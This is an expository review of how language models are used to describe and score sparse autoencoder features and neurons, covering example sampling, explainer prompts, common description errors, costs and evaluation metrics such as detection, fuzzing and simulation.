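With stratified sampling, the number of verdicts in the list doesn't depend on luck. Two examples from each tenth of the ranking always give two verdicts and 18 weather reports. Readers may still overlook two verdicts, so the sample also has to be large enough. A list of 40 examples, for instance, would include four.

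Here "random" means random among the tokens that activate the feature. Random passages from the whole corpus would be nearly useless. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. If such tokens are scattered independently, a hundred random passages of 32 tokens would have a 73% chance of containing none of them.

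Which sample is best depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the invented feature has an activation of 10 on each of 100 verdict tokens and 1 on each of 900 weather-report tokens. The verdicts are 10% of the active tokens but account for 53% of the total activation. An SAE feature changes the reconstructed internal state in proportion to its activation, so the top examples show where it contributes most at a single token. They don't show what an active feature usually indicates, and someone who assumed that any activity meant a verdict would be wrong on 90% of this feature's active tokens. The Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues is a milder real case, since its strong activations are nearly all on Arabic text and its weak ones are mixed.

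The problem is worse for inputs that researchers synthesise. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of an image neuron that responds to random noise, such as television static. A method that constructs the "optimal" input for this neuron may produce a plain grey square. If every pixel varies randomly around grey, the grey square is the single most likely image, yet practically no noisy image looks like it. A search through real images would return static, so activating examples from a corpus are safer in this respect.

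Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a more general limit. They suppose that someone knows the inputs on which a unit f has its highest and lowest values, along with those two values, f_max and f_min. How well can this person predict f on any other input x? One option is always to guess the midpoint, which guarantees that

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

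Guessing the midpoint of a unit's range gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error for an arbitrary unit in a neural network. No method can even reliably tell whether the value of such a unit is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

If f can be any function, then for any value a method predicts at x, there is a function with the same extremes whose value at x is at the end of the range farther from the prediction. Someone who has seen only the extremes cannot tell this function from f. Assumptions about f help only if they are very strong, for example that f is a straight-line function of a single number.

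This theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and real features may be much more predictable. A list of activating examples also contains more than one input, but if all 20 come from the top of the activation range, they don't establish what the feature does in the middle. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the worst case can be built. They modified an image network so that the synthesised images for its last layer belonged to the wrong units, while its accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

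### Narrow descriptions and broad ones

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of examples matters, using features of Gemma 2 9B. A language model described the features from examples chosen in one of three ways: the strongest, a random selection of active snippets, or a stratified sample. It was usually given 40 snippets per feature.

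They then tested each description on 100 snippets that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. The table gives the median score for three tests. Fuzzing tests whether a language model can use the description to recognise correctly marked tokens, and detection tests whether it can recognise activating snippets. The third test measures how well an automatic measure of text similarity matches the description to those snippets. On all three, 0.5 is chance.

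| Examples used for the description | Marked tokens | Whole snippets | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The differences were small compared with those between features, and descriptions from the strongest examples scored highest on text similarity. The results for each activation band are more informative. Descriptions from the strongest examples were better at rejecting snippets that didn't activate the feature but missed more of the weakly activating ones. All three kinds of description did worse on weaker activations, but those from the strongest examples declined the most. This weakness would not have shown up in a test that used only strong activations.

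Paulo and colleagues give an example of a description that was too narrow. Given only the strongest examples, the language model described a feature as representing buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, as in chemistry or computing. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider description based on these examples scored 0.95 on marked tokens and 0.93 on whole snippets, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. The feature seems to respond partly to spelling, like the coffee feature that was also active on "coffin", but the strongest examples suggested only a concept.

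Another feature had the opposite problem. Its strongest examples led to a description of it as being about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. When the language model was given examples from across the whole range, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. This description fits almost any English sentence and scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely above chance.

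These two failures have different causes. For the buffer feature, the strongest examples didn't contain the other words, so no reader could have found them there. For the food feature, the pattern was probably present in the wider sample but hard to see among the weaker examples, so a better reader might have found it. This favors showing examples from every band while keeping the bands separate, so that the reader can identify a pattern among the strongest examples and then check how far down the bands it continues.

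Raising the number of examples from 10 to 40 increased the median score on marked tokens from 0.73 to 0.76, but 60 examples did no better than 40. The lack of further improvement may be due to a limit of the language model that read the examples.

Comparing the strongest examples with low-activation ones can also help clarify what a feature responds to. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of SAE features for images, a language model had to predict which image would activate a feature more strongly. It did substantially better when it saw images with low activations as well as the strongest ones. But if two properties always occur together in the collection, low-activation images can't show which one the feature responds to.

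### Rare features

Some features have few or no examples, however the researcher samples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and counted how often each feature was active. They used two corpora, RedPajama and the Pile. The Pile was closer to the text the SAEs were trained on. The dashes mark figures they don't report.

| Features in the SAE | Corpus | Passage length in tokens | Active at most about 200 times | Never active |
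|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131,000 | Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 | about 10% | – |

With RedPajama and short passages, about 20,000 of the 131,000 features in a layer had no activating examples. Most of these would have had some in the Pile, so a feature without examples is not necessarily dead, meaning that it never activates on any input. Even if the tokens are independent and come from a single corpus, zero activations in 10 million means only that the true rate is probably below about 3 in 10 million.

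The larger SAE had a greater share of rare features than the smaller one, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that it learned more dataset-specific features. If so, the choice of corpus will matter more as SAEs grow.

The corpus mattered much less for features that did have examples. Descriptions from RedPajama had a median score of 0.74 on whole snippets, and those from the Pile had 0.76. Van der Ben and colleagues also found stable averages, but they found large changes for individual features, which these medians don't rule out.

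Studies often leave out rare features, so their averages mainly describe the common ones. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, 258 of the Pythia features they sampled had at least one activating example in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. Requiring exactly ten examples would have removed 51% of the Apertus features.

A common feature can also have a rare trigger, which a list of the feature's top examples will miss if the corpus doesn't include it. *From Input to Output* describes a feature whose examples on Neuronpedia don't include "endforeach", a keyword that ends a loop in the programming language PHP. The researchers put tokens from the model's vocabulary into six short templates and measured the feature's activation. "Endforeach" activated the feature most strongly in five templates and second most strongly in the sixth.

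This kind of scan can also miss what a feature responds to, because it supplies very little context. In the scan, another feature did not activate on any token until the researchers added the word "Despite".

### Features that depend on distant text

The length of the passage that the model processes limits what an activating example can show. A feature that responds to something 500 tokens earlier can't do so in a 256-token passage. This may be why the share of features that were never active fell from 15% to 5% when Paulo and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens, the length on which the SAE had been trained.

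A short snippet can also hide what activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues used snippets of 32 tokens, with the active token in any position. If the active token is fifth, the reader sees only four tokens of the text that could have influenced it. If a feature were active whenever a passage repeated a sentence from the previous page, the snippets would show sentences on unrelated subjects, and the reader would probably call the feature noisy.

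Paulo and colleagues found that 32-token snippets were enough to explain most features, and that moderate changes in snippet length changed the typical score little. They still expected their method to fail on features that depend on longer contexts, and left these for later work. Longer snippets would have required them to show fewer examples or pay for a more capable language model.

Neo and colleagues adjusted the length of each example by cutting text from the beginning of the prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. This reduced one full news article to a short passage about baseball stadiums that ends in "come and", just before the predicted word "go". The reader then sees roughly as much context as the neuron needs. But they discarded any prompt that was still longer than 100 tokens, which removed the examples that depended most on distant text.

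## How a language model summarises the examples

The language model that writes a feature's description, called the explainer, usually has no access to the network that contains the feature. Researchers paste some activating examples into a prompt, and the explainer replies with a phrase or a sentence. It has the same evidence as a person reading the examples, so accidental patterns and a lopsided sample can mislead it in the same way.

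### From snippets to a description

Paulo and colleagues use a prompt in three parts. In the first, they instruct the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B in most of their experiments, to summarise what the examples have in common in one short description, without listing several possible interpretations. The explainer must put the description on the last line after a fixed tag, so that a program can find it.

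The second part shows how to do the task. One worked example has three snippets containing the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each snippet gives their strengths, such as 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." This is an odd answer to teach from, because the positive sentiment could easily be a coincidence in these snippets.

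The third part contains the examples for the feature itself, usually 40 snippets of 32 tokens in the same format.

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a feature that was active in these snippets, which they shortened:

- "will return to about its"
- "will contractively return"
- "and a return of responsibility"
- "want to quickly circle back"
- "were forced to retreat"

Three of the five examples contain "return", but others use "circle back" and "retreat", so the pattern has to be in the shared meaning rather than the word. The explainer also described the feature by its meaning, as prepositions and verbs for "directional movement or change", often with "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

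The middle of that description is good, but the rest is imprecise. "Return" is a noun in the third snippet, so "prepositions and verbs" is wrong for one of the five. A "shift in position, state, or context" would also include moving to Paris or turning blue, but none of these snippets describes anything like that. The broader wording may come from other examples, since the explainer normally sees 40.

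A second language model then used the description to decide which of five new snippets activate the feature. It accepted "We needed to go back-to", a snippet containing "regression", and one about game species that "were driven". It rejected one about a baritone and one about "students entering". Entering is a directional movement, so a literal reader could have accepted the snippet about students too. The description worked here partly because the second model didn't take all of it literally.

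### What else goes into the prompt

The first widely used prompt, from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2, listed the tokens one per line, each followed by its activation. Neuronpedia still offers this format as *oai_token-act-pair*, with newer explainer models. Splitting up the text this way makes it hard to read, apparently for language models as well as people. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) got better descriptions when they left the text whole and put brackets around the strongly active tokens.

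Some prompts also include the output tokens that the feature promotes. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak, the most strongly activating token, and the ten most promoted output tokens. The promoted tokens can help explain a feature whose examples look meaningless. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), a post by the research group EleutherAI, describes a feature that was active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. Its most promoted tokens were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants, and Llama 3 70B changed its description once it took them into account.

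Promoted tokens can also be noise, so the explainer needs instructions on how much weight to give them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs it to treat the activating snippets as the primary evidence and to use promoted tokens only when they form a clear pattern. When they do, a tight cluster, such as the name of one city, takes precedence over a broader category. The explainer also gets the text that the network was processing, but may use it only to choose between interpretations that the snippets already support.

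Studies also differ in the snippets they use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, for a total of up to 30. Each snippet contains the active token and up to 32 tokens before it, but leaves out later text, which can't have affected the activation.

Small changes to a prompt can completely change the description. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) compares five prompts on the same neurons, with GPT-3.5 as the explainer. For one neuron, the original prompt produced "words related to financial markets and economic conditions", while two of the revised prompts produced descriptions about the word "to". The financial description was rated 1.4 and the other two 4.8. It probably summarised the topic of some snippets accurately, and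 a person reading for the topic would make the same mistake.

### Descriptions by people and by language models

OpenAI introduced the method in May 2023, when it had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. More than 1,000 descriptions, only about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these high-scoring neurons not very interesting. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151.

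OpenAI's contractors, who were not interpretability researchers, wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, the best language model of the time. More capable explainers got higher scores, but Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the improvement as slow in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

Two years later, Paulo and colleagues found little difference between human and model-written descriptions of SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. The table shows median scores. The first three columns are the tests from the comparison of sampling methods, where chance is 0.5. The last column is a correlation like OpenAI's, where a random description scores about zero.

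| Who wrote the description | Marked tokens | Whole snippets | Text similarity | Predicted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the test most like OpenAI's, the person scored higher than Claude: the middle half of the person's scores ran from 0.32 to 0.39, and the middle half of Claude's from 0.28 to 0.32. People and models scored about the same only on the tests that ask for a yes or no about each snippet. OpenAI also described neurons rather than SAE features, and neurons are harder for both people and models to describe.

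The person described only 100 features, which is a small sample. Paulo and colleagues developed their prompt with Llama 70B, and they think Claude might have done better with a prompt developed for it. EleutherAI adds that people don't always write with these tests in mind, so a description that a person finds useful may score lower than it should.

### Training a better explainer

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained an explainer that scored higher than a person. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, so they collected examples for each sign separately.

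GPT-4o mini wrote 50 descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and an automatic scorer picked the best one for each sign. Choi and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini to produce these descriptions from the examples. The trained model wrote 25 descriptions for each sign of every neuron, and the highest-scoring one went into the database.

For comparison, one of the study's authors, chosen because their descriptions had scored highest among four experts, described 100 of the neurons. On new examples, the trained explainer's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, and the explainer scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

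The comparison favoured the explainer. The expert could see the scores and revise, but made about three attempts per neuron, while the explainer had 25. The scorer had also been trained on descriptions in the explainer's style. When Choi and colleagues used a scorer without that training, the explainer averaged 0.38 and the expert 0.34, and the explainer scored higher on 65 neurons. The explainer was probably still better (p = 0.02), but only slightly.

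These comparisons all used explainers from 2024 or earlier, and language models have improved a great deal since. It is hard to tell how much the newer ones help, because studies tend to change the procedure along with the model. *SAGE* (2025), for example, compares descriptions by GPT-5 with those on Neuronpedia, but GPT-5 also designs tests and reviews the results. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also uses Neuronpedia's descriptions as a baseline, but its explainer has special training.

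How well a model describes features may depend on more than its general ability. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to describe the features of Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B itself and its instruction-tuned version did this significantly better than the other models, which suggests that a model can use its own internal representations.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) generate descriptions without examples. They add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's internal state and train the later layers to describe the feature. The trained model can also describe features that weren't in its training data. This avoids the problem of choosing a sample, but anyone who doubts a description still has to look at activating examples or test the feature.

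### Which choices make a difference

Paulo and colleagues also varied the prompt one part at a time. One part was chain of thought, in which the explainer reasons in steps before it answers. It first lists some marked tokens, then describes what the snippets share, and finally forms a hypothesis.

| Change | Marked tokens | Whole snippets | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 examples to 40 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
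| Activation strengths added | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Chain of thought added | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.65 |

The size of the explainer mattered more than any of these. Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B raised the score on marked tokens from 0.70 to 0.76, but switching from Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not raise it further.

All these effects are small compared with the differences between features. With the standard prompt, the middle half of the features scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on marked tokens, so choosing an easier feature would raise the score far more than improving the prompt.

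Choi and colleagues found that chain of thought lowered their scores. They suspect it made the 25 descriptions more alike, which would leave the scorer less to choose from. Adding more worked examples to the prompt also lowered the scores, and a single example worked best. If similarity between descriptions explains both results, they may not apply to someone who asks for only one description, although extra worked examples hurt in that case too.

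### Does more context make descriptions vaguer?

Liu and Deng (2026) write in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that giving the explainer more context can make its explanations vaguer. In this field, "context" normally means the text around a token, so a reader might conclude that long snippets make explanations worse.

The EleutherAI post they cite tested adding information to the explainer's prompt, not lengthening the snippets. EleutherAI added chain of thought, activation strengths and promoted tokens, the kinds of information that a person might consult on Neuronpedia. The scores did not improve significantly, and the explainer tended to "overthink" and include irrelevant details in its descriptions. EleutherAI suggested that the explainer, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B, might be the cause, and planned to look into it.

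Later experiments by Paulo and colleagues, who include the same researchers, support the claim only weakly. Including activation strengths helped slightly. Chain of thought lowered the text-similarity score by 0.03, as one would expect if the descriptions had become vaguer, but made almost no difference to the other two scores. The word "context" suggests snippet length, but that had little effect on any of the typical scores.

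There is better evidence that a wider range of examples can make a description vaguer. When the explainer's examples included weak activations, its description of the food feature became one about prepositions and articles. But the same change improved the description of the buffer feature, so the effect isn't general.

### Typical mistakes

Language models that label features often overlook spelling. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one feature in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, next to a snippet about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the feature "con" and GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech". Both labels fit the snippet, but "con" is more likely to be right because features in early layers often respond to a particular token regardless of the surrounding text, as EleutherAI found in GPT-2.

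Choi and colleagues give a case in which the scores identify the better description. One neuron's examples include a legal notice in capitals with the word "ABLE", a bug report marked "NOTABUG", an Italian sentence with "stabilito" and a passage in Russian. These are five of the descriptions that their explainer wrote, in shortened form:

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
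| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

In the third description, the explainer seems to have generalised from the meaning of words like "stable" instead of their letters. The spelling pattern may be harder for a language model to detect because it reads text as tokens, and the letters "ab" can be part of many different tokens. Generating several descriptions makes it more likely that at least one will identify the pattern. If an explainer found it in one try out of five, a single description would miss it 80% of the time, while 25 independent ones would all miss it only 0.4% of the time.

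Another common mistake is to describe the marked tokens but leave out the context the feature needs to activate. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on phrases like "is needed" and "is technically correct". Their explainer described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This description was enough to recognise correctly marked tokens (0.90) but not to tell which snippets activate the feature (0.43, below chance), since nearly every English text contains such a verb.

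The prompt encourages overly broad descriptions because it usually contains only snippets that activate the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that "stop" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus, 300 times after "don't" and 100 times after "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" fits all 400 activating cases but also 9,600 others, so it is right only 4% of the time. The prompt contains none of those 9,600 cases, which would show that the description is too broad. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" fits only activating cases but is too narrow, because it misses the quarter of them that follow "won't".

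Some descriptions are so general that they exclude almost nothing. For a feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues' explainer wrote that it responds to proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which seems to cover almost every noun. The explainer has to fit 40 snippets with one sentence, and a general description is more likely to fit them all. It may also be accurate if the feature is polysemantic. The reader can't tell from the description alone whether the feature is polysemantic or the explainer missed a more specific pattern.

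Occasionally the explainer model includes its working in the label. One label on Neuronpedia, written by OpenAI's o3, begins with the number 3 and a note that the promoted tokens are mostly photography terms, before giving the description "photo captions".

### What descriptions cost

Descriptions are now cheap enough for researchers to generate one for every feature in an SAE. The figures below are for one million features or neurons. They exclude the cost of running the corpus through the network to collect the examples, which Meng and colleagues consider a serious expense at scale.

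| Source | Explainer | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, prices of 30 July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $160 |
| EleutherAI, prices of 30 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 |
| Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | Trained GPT-4o mini, with scoring | $46,000 |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | $200 |

The figure from Choi and colleagues stands out because they bought many descriptions and kept few. They spent $15,951 on writing them and $5,174 on scoring, or 4.6 cents per neuron. With 25 descriptions for each of two signs, the writing alone comes to

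$15,951 / (458,752 × 50) ≈ $0.0007

per description, or about $700 per million. A single description was therefore cheap, and most of the money went on having 50 of them.

Their expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron to describe only one sign. At the $70 an hour paid to experts in the DECODE study, that would cost $4.20, about 90 times the cost of the automatic method. Describing one sign of every neuron at this speed would take 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

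For Anthropic's SAE with 34 million features, having one expert judge a description of each feature would cost at least $30 million. At the prices above, Llama 3.1 70B could write the descriptions for about $6,800 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about $116,000.

Language models are also faster than human experts. EleutherAI measured about three seconds per description with Llama 3 70B on one graphics card. At that rate, describing every feature in an SAE with 16,384 features would take about 14 hours. An expert would need more than 200 hours just to check descriptions that somebody else had written.

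### What a description can be used for

Once every feature has a description, a researcher can search the descriptions for a topic instead of paging through features. The interface that Choi and colleagues built on their database lets people find neurons by subject, group similar ones and change their activations together. A researcher would still have to read the snippets for the few neurons that matter, but could skip those for the other 450,000.

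Search results depend on the accuracy of the labels. Users of this interface found neurons with labels about the Bible that were also active on text with no biblical content. The trained explainer was given only the strongest examples, and Choi and colleagues noticed that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover. Training the explainer further wouldn't fix this, because its prompt never included the weaker examples.

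A description also gives the reader a claim to test. If a neuron is described as responding to "word fragments such as 'ab'", it should respond to "cabbage" and "laboratory", but not to a translation of "stable" that doesn't contain "ab". Anyone can check this by entering those words and looking at the activations. A vague description such as "technical or context-specific words" is harder to test because almost any result would be compatible with it.

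## How a description is scored

An explainer writes a description to fit the snippets in its prompt, so a good fit to those snippets is weak evidence that the description is accurate. Researchers therefore test the description on snippets the explainer hasn't seen. They usually give the description to a second language model, the scorer, which uses it to predict how the feature responds to each new snippet. A program then compares the predictions with the feature's actual activations.

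### Detection

In detection, the scorer reads whole snippets and decides for each one whether it activates the feature. Take an invented feature that is active on the words "river", "stream" and "current", whatever they mean, and suppose that an explainer has described it as "flowing water". A test with ten snippets might go like this:

| Snippet | Activates the feature | Scorer's answer | Result |
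|---|---|---|---|
| the river had burst its banks | yes | yes | hit |
| a stream ran behind the mill | yes | yes | hit |
| swept away by the current | yes | yes | hit |
| a steady stream of visitors | yes | no | miss |
| the current passes through the coil | yes | no | miss |
| she turned on the tap | no | yes | false alarm |
| the train leaves at noon | no | no | correct rejection |
| he signed the contract | no | no | correct rejection |
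| two eggs and some flour | no | no | correct rejection |
| the court adjourned | no | no | correct rejection |

Five snippets activate the feature, and the scorer accepted three of them, so the recall is 3/5 = 0.60. It accepted four snippets in total, three of them rightly, so the precision is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The accuracy, which is the share of all ten answers that are right, is 0.70. Paulo and colleagues report detection as an accuracy.

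Precision and recall are more informative than accuracy because they separate two faults, either of which could produce an accuracy of 0.70. The two misses lower recall and show that "flowing water" is too narrow, since it leaves out visitors and electricity. The false alarm lowers precision and shows that the description is also too broad, since it includes a tap.

Detection is lenient in that the scorer doesn't have to identify which word activates the feature. It could accept the second snippet because it mentions the mill and still be right.

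### Fuzzing and simulation

Fuzzing tests individual tokens. A program marks some tokens in each snippet, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the description. The scorer should accept "a stream ran behind the mill" if the program marks "stream" and reject it if the program marks "behind". A description that names the right kind of word but leaves out the necessary context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

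Simulation is the older method, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL. The score is the Pearson correlation between the scorer's predictions p for every token and the actual activations a:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose the snippet is "water from the stream", on which the invented feature has the activations (0, 0, 0, 8). A scorer that knows only "flowing water" might predict (4, 0, 0, 4). Both lists have an average of 2, and the correlation is

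r = 16 / √(16 × 48) ≈ 0.58

A prediction of (0, 0, 0, 4) would have given a correlation of 1, although the value for "stream" is only half what it should be. The correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale.

Paulo and colleagues argue that yes-or-no predictions are enough for SAE features. Such a feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so a scorer that identifies where it is active and predicts its average strength there should account for most of the variation in its activation. They also object that simulation concentrates on activating texts, although these are less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for an SAE feature. It seems more important to them that a description rules out the other texts.

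### Surprisal and embedding

The other two scores don't ask the scorer any questions. For surprisal, a language model computes how probable a snippet x is after the description z, and how probable it is after a default description z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The snippet's value is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

If the description "flowing water" makes the snippet "the river had burst its banks" twice as probable, the snippet's log-probability rises by ln 2, or about 0.7. A good description should raise the log-probability of activating snippets more than that of inactive ones.

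For the embedding score, a small model turns the description and each snippet into vectors, and a program measures how similar their directions are. Search engines use the same kind of text similarity to match queries to documents.

Both methods give each snippet a number instead of a yes or no. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating snippet has a higher number than a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If two activating snippets have 0.6 and 0.3 and two inactive ones have 0.4 and 0.1, the activating snippet is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

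### Human ratings and costs

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement. People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 snippets, at least five per description, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score's ranking of the descriptions and the human ranking. It also shows each score's correlation with simulation, which they measured on 800 other descriptions, and the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 snippets each. Dashes mark figures they don't give.

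| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 0.60 | – | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | – | – | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 | $50 with a small separate model | |

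With only 81 descriptions, the difference between 0.69 and 0.59 could be chance, but the drop to about 0.33 probably isn't. The scale also seems to suit texts on which the feature is active. If the raters saw only such texts, their ratings would reflect recall and provide little information about precision.

The cheaper version of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, which the companies that sell the most capable closed models don't provide. Researchers who use those models have to run simulation one token at a time, which costs about 30 times as much as fuzzing. Scoring a million descriptions by fuzzing with Llama 70B would cost about $6,800, compared with only $200 to write them. Nearly three quarters of the text the scorer reads is the same from prompt to prompt, so storing and reusing it could lower the cost.

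The same description can score high on one method and low on another. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature as responding to web addresses with query parameters, and the description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. A marked web address is easy to tell from other marked text, but the description doesn't help predict which part of the address activates the feature. Another feature is active on "plus", in sentences such as one about potato bread. Its description, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, which is below chance. The sentence about bread may contain a conjunction, but it has little in common with a description of conjunctions. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

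### A stricter test of high-scoring descriptions

A high score does not guarantee that a description is accurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation. They interpreted each description as the claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. (They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output, which is a separate question.)

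To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on each phrase. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fit the description. They also checked GPT-3.5's sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest.

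The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. The neurons were inactive on about a third of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions missed half of the tokens that activated the neurons. A neuron for "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" but not on "2003". One for reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another. One for "color-related words" was inactive on "magenta" but active in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery.

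The descriptions still did far better than random pairings of descriptions and neurons, which had an F1 of zero. A neuron's F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with its original score, but all 300 neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weak when one of the quantities hardly varies. The result shows that a description scoring 0.95 is no more reliable than one scoring 0.82, but one scoring 0.8 could still be better than one scoring 0.2.

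Huang and colleagues' test was also stricter than OpenAI's claim, because it counted any activation above zero. OpenAI said that a description with a score above 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations, so some of the errors are weak activations that the descriptions never covered. The descriptions were also written by a 2023 language model and describe neurons, so the exact figures are weak evidence about SAE features today.

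The reason why such errors escaped the original score still applies. Huang and colleagues explain it with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest five all contain "2000", so only a random text could reveal the mistake. If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

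1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, this description can get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of its two years. A hundred random texts would include "2001" about 9.5% of the time, and a tester would need roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from the description. Half of the phrases that fit "2000 and 2001" contain "2001", so the error appears almost immediately.

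### Why the choice of inactive texts matters

A scorer can reject most random texts without much help from the description. In the invented detection test, a train timetable or a list of ingredients is obviously not about flowing water. Suppose the tester replaces the texts about the train, the contract and the eggs with "the tide was going out", "the canal overflowed" and "water poured from the gutter", none of which activates the feature. The scorer would probably accept all three, giving it three hits and four false alarms. Precision would fall from 0.75 to 3/7, or 0.43, and accuracy from 0.70 to 0.40, even though the feature, description and scorer are the same.

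The proportion of inactive texts matters too. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of activating snippets and 5% of inactive ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

But if only one snippet in a thousand activates the feature, as is common for SAE features, the precision in the corpus is

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

Fewer than 2% of the texts in the corpus that fit the description activate the feature. Most tests use equal numbers of active and inactive snippets because the alternative is to read a thousand inactive snippets for every active one.

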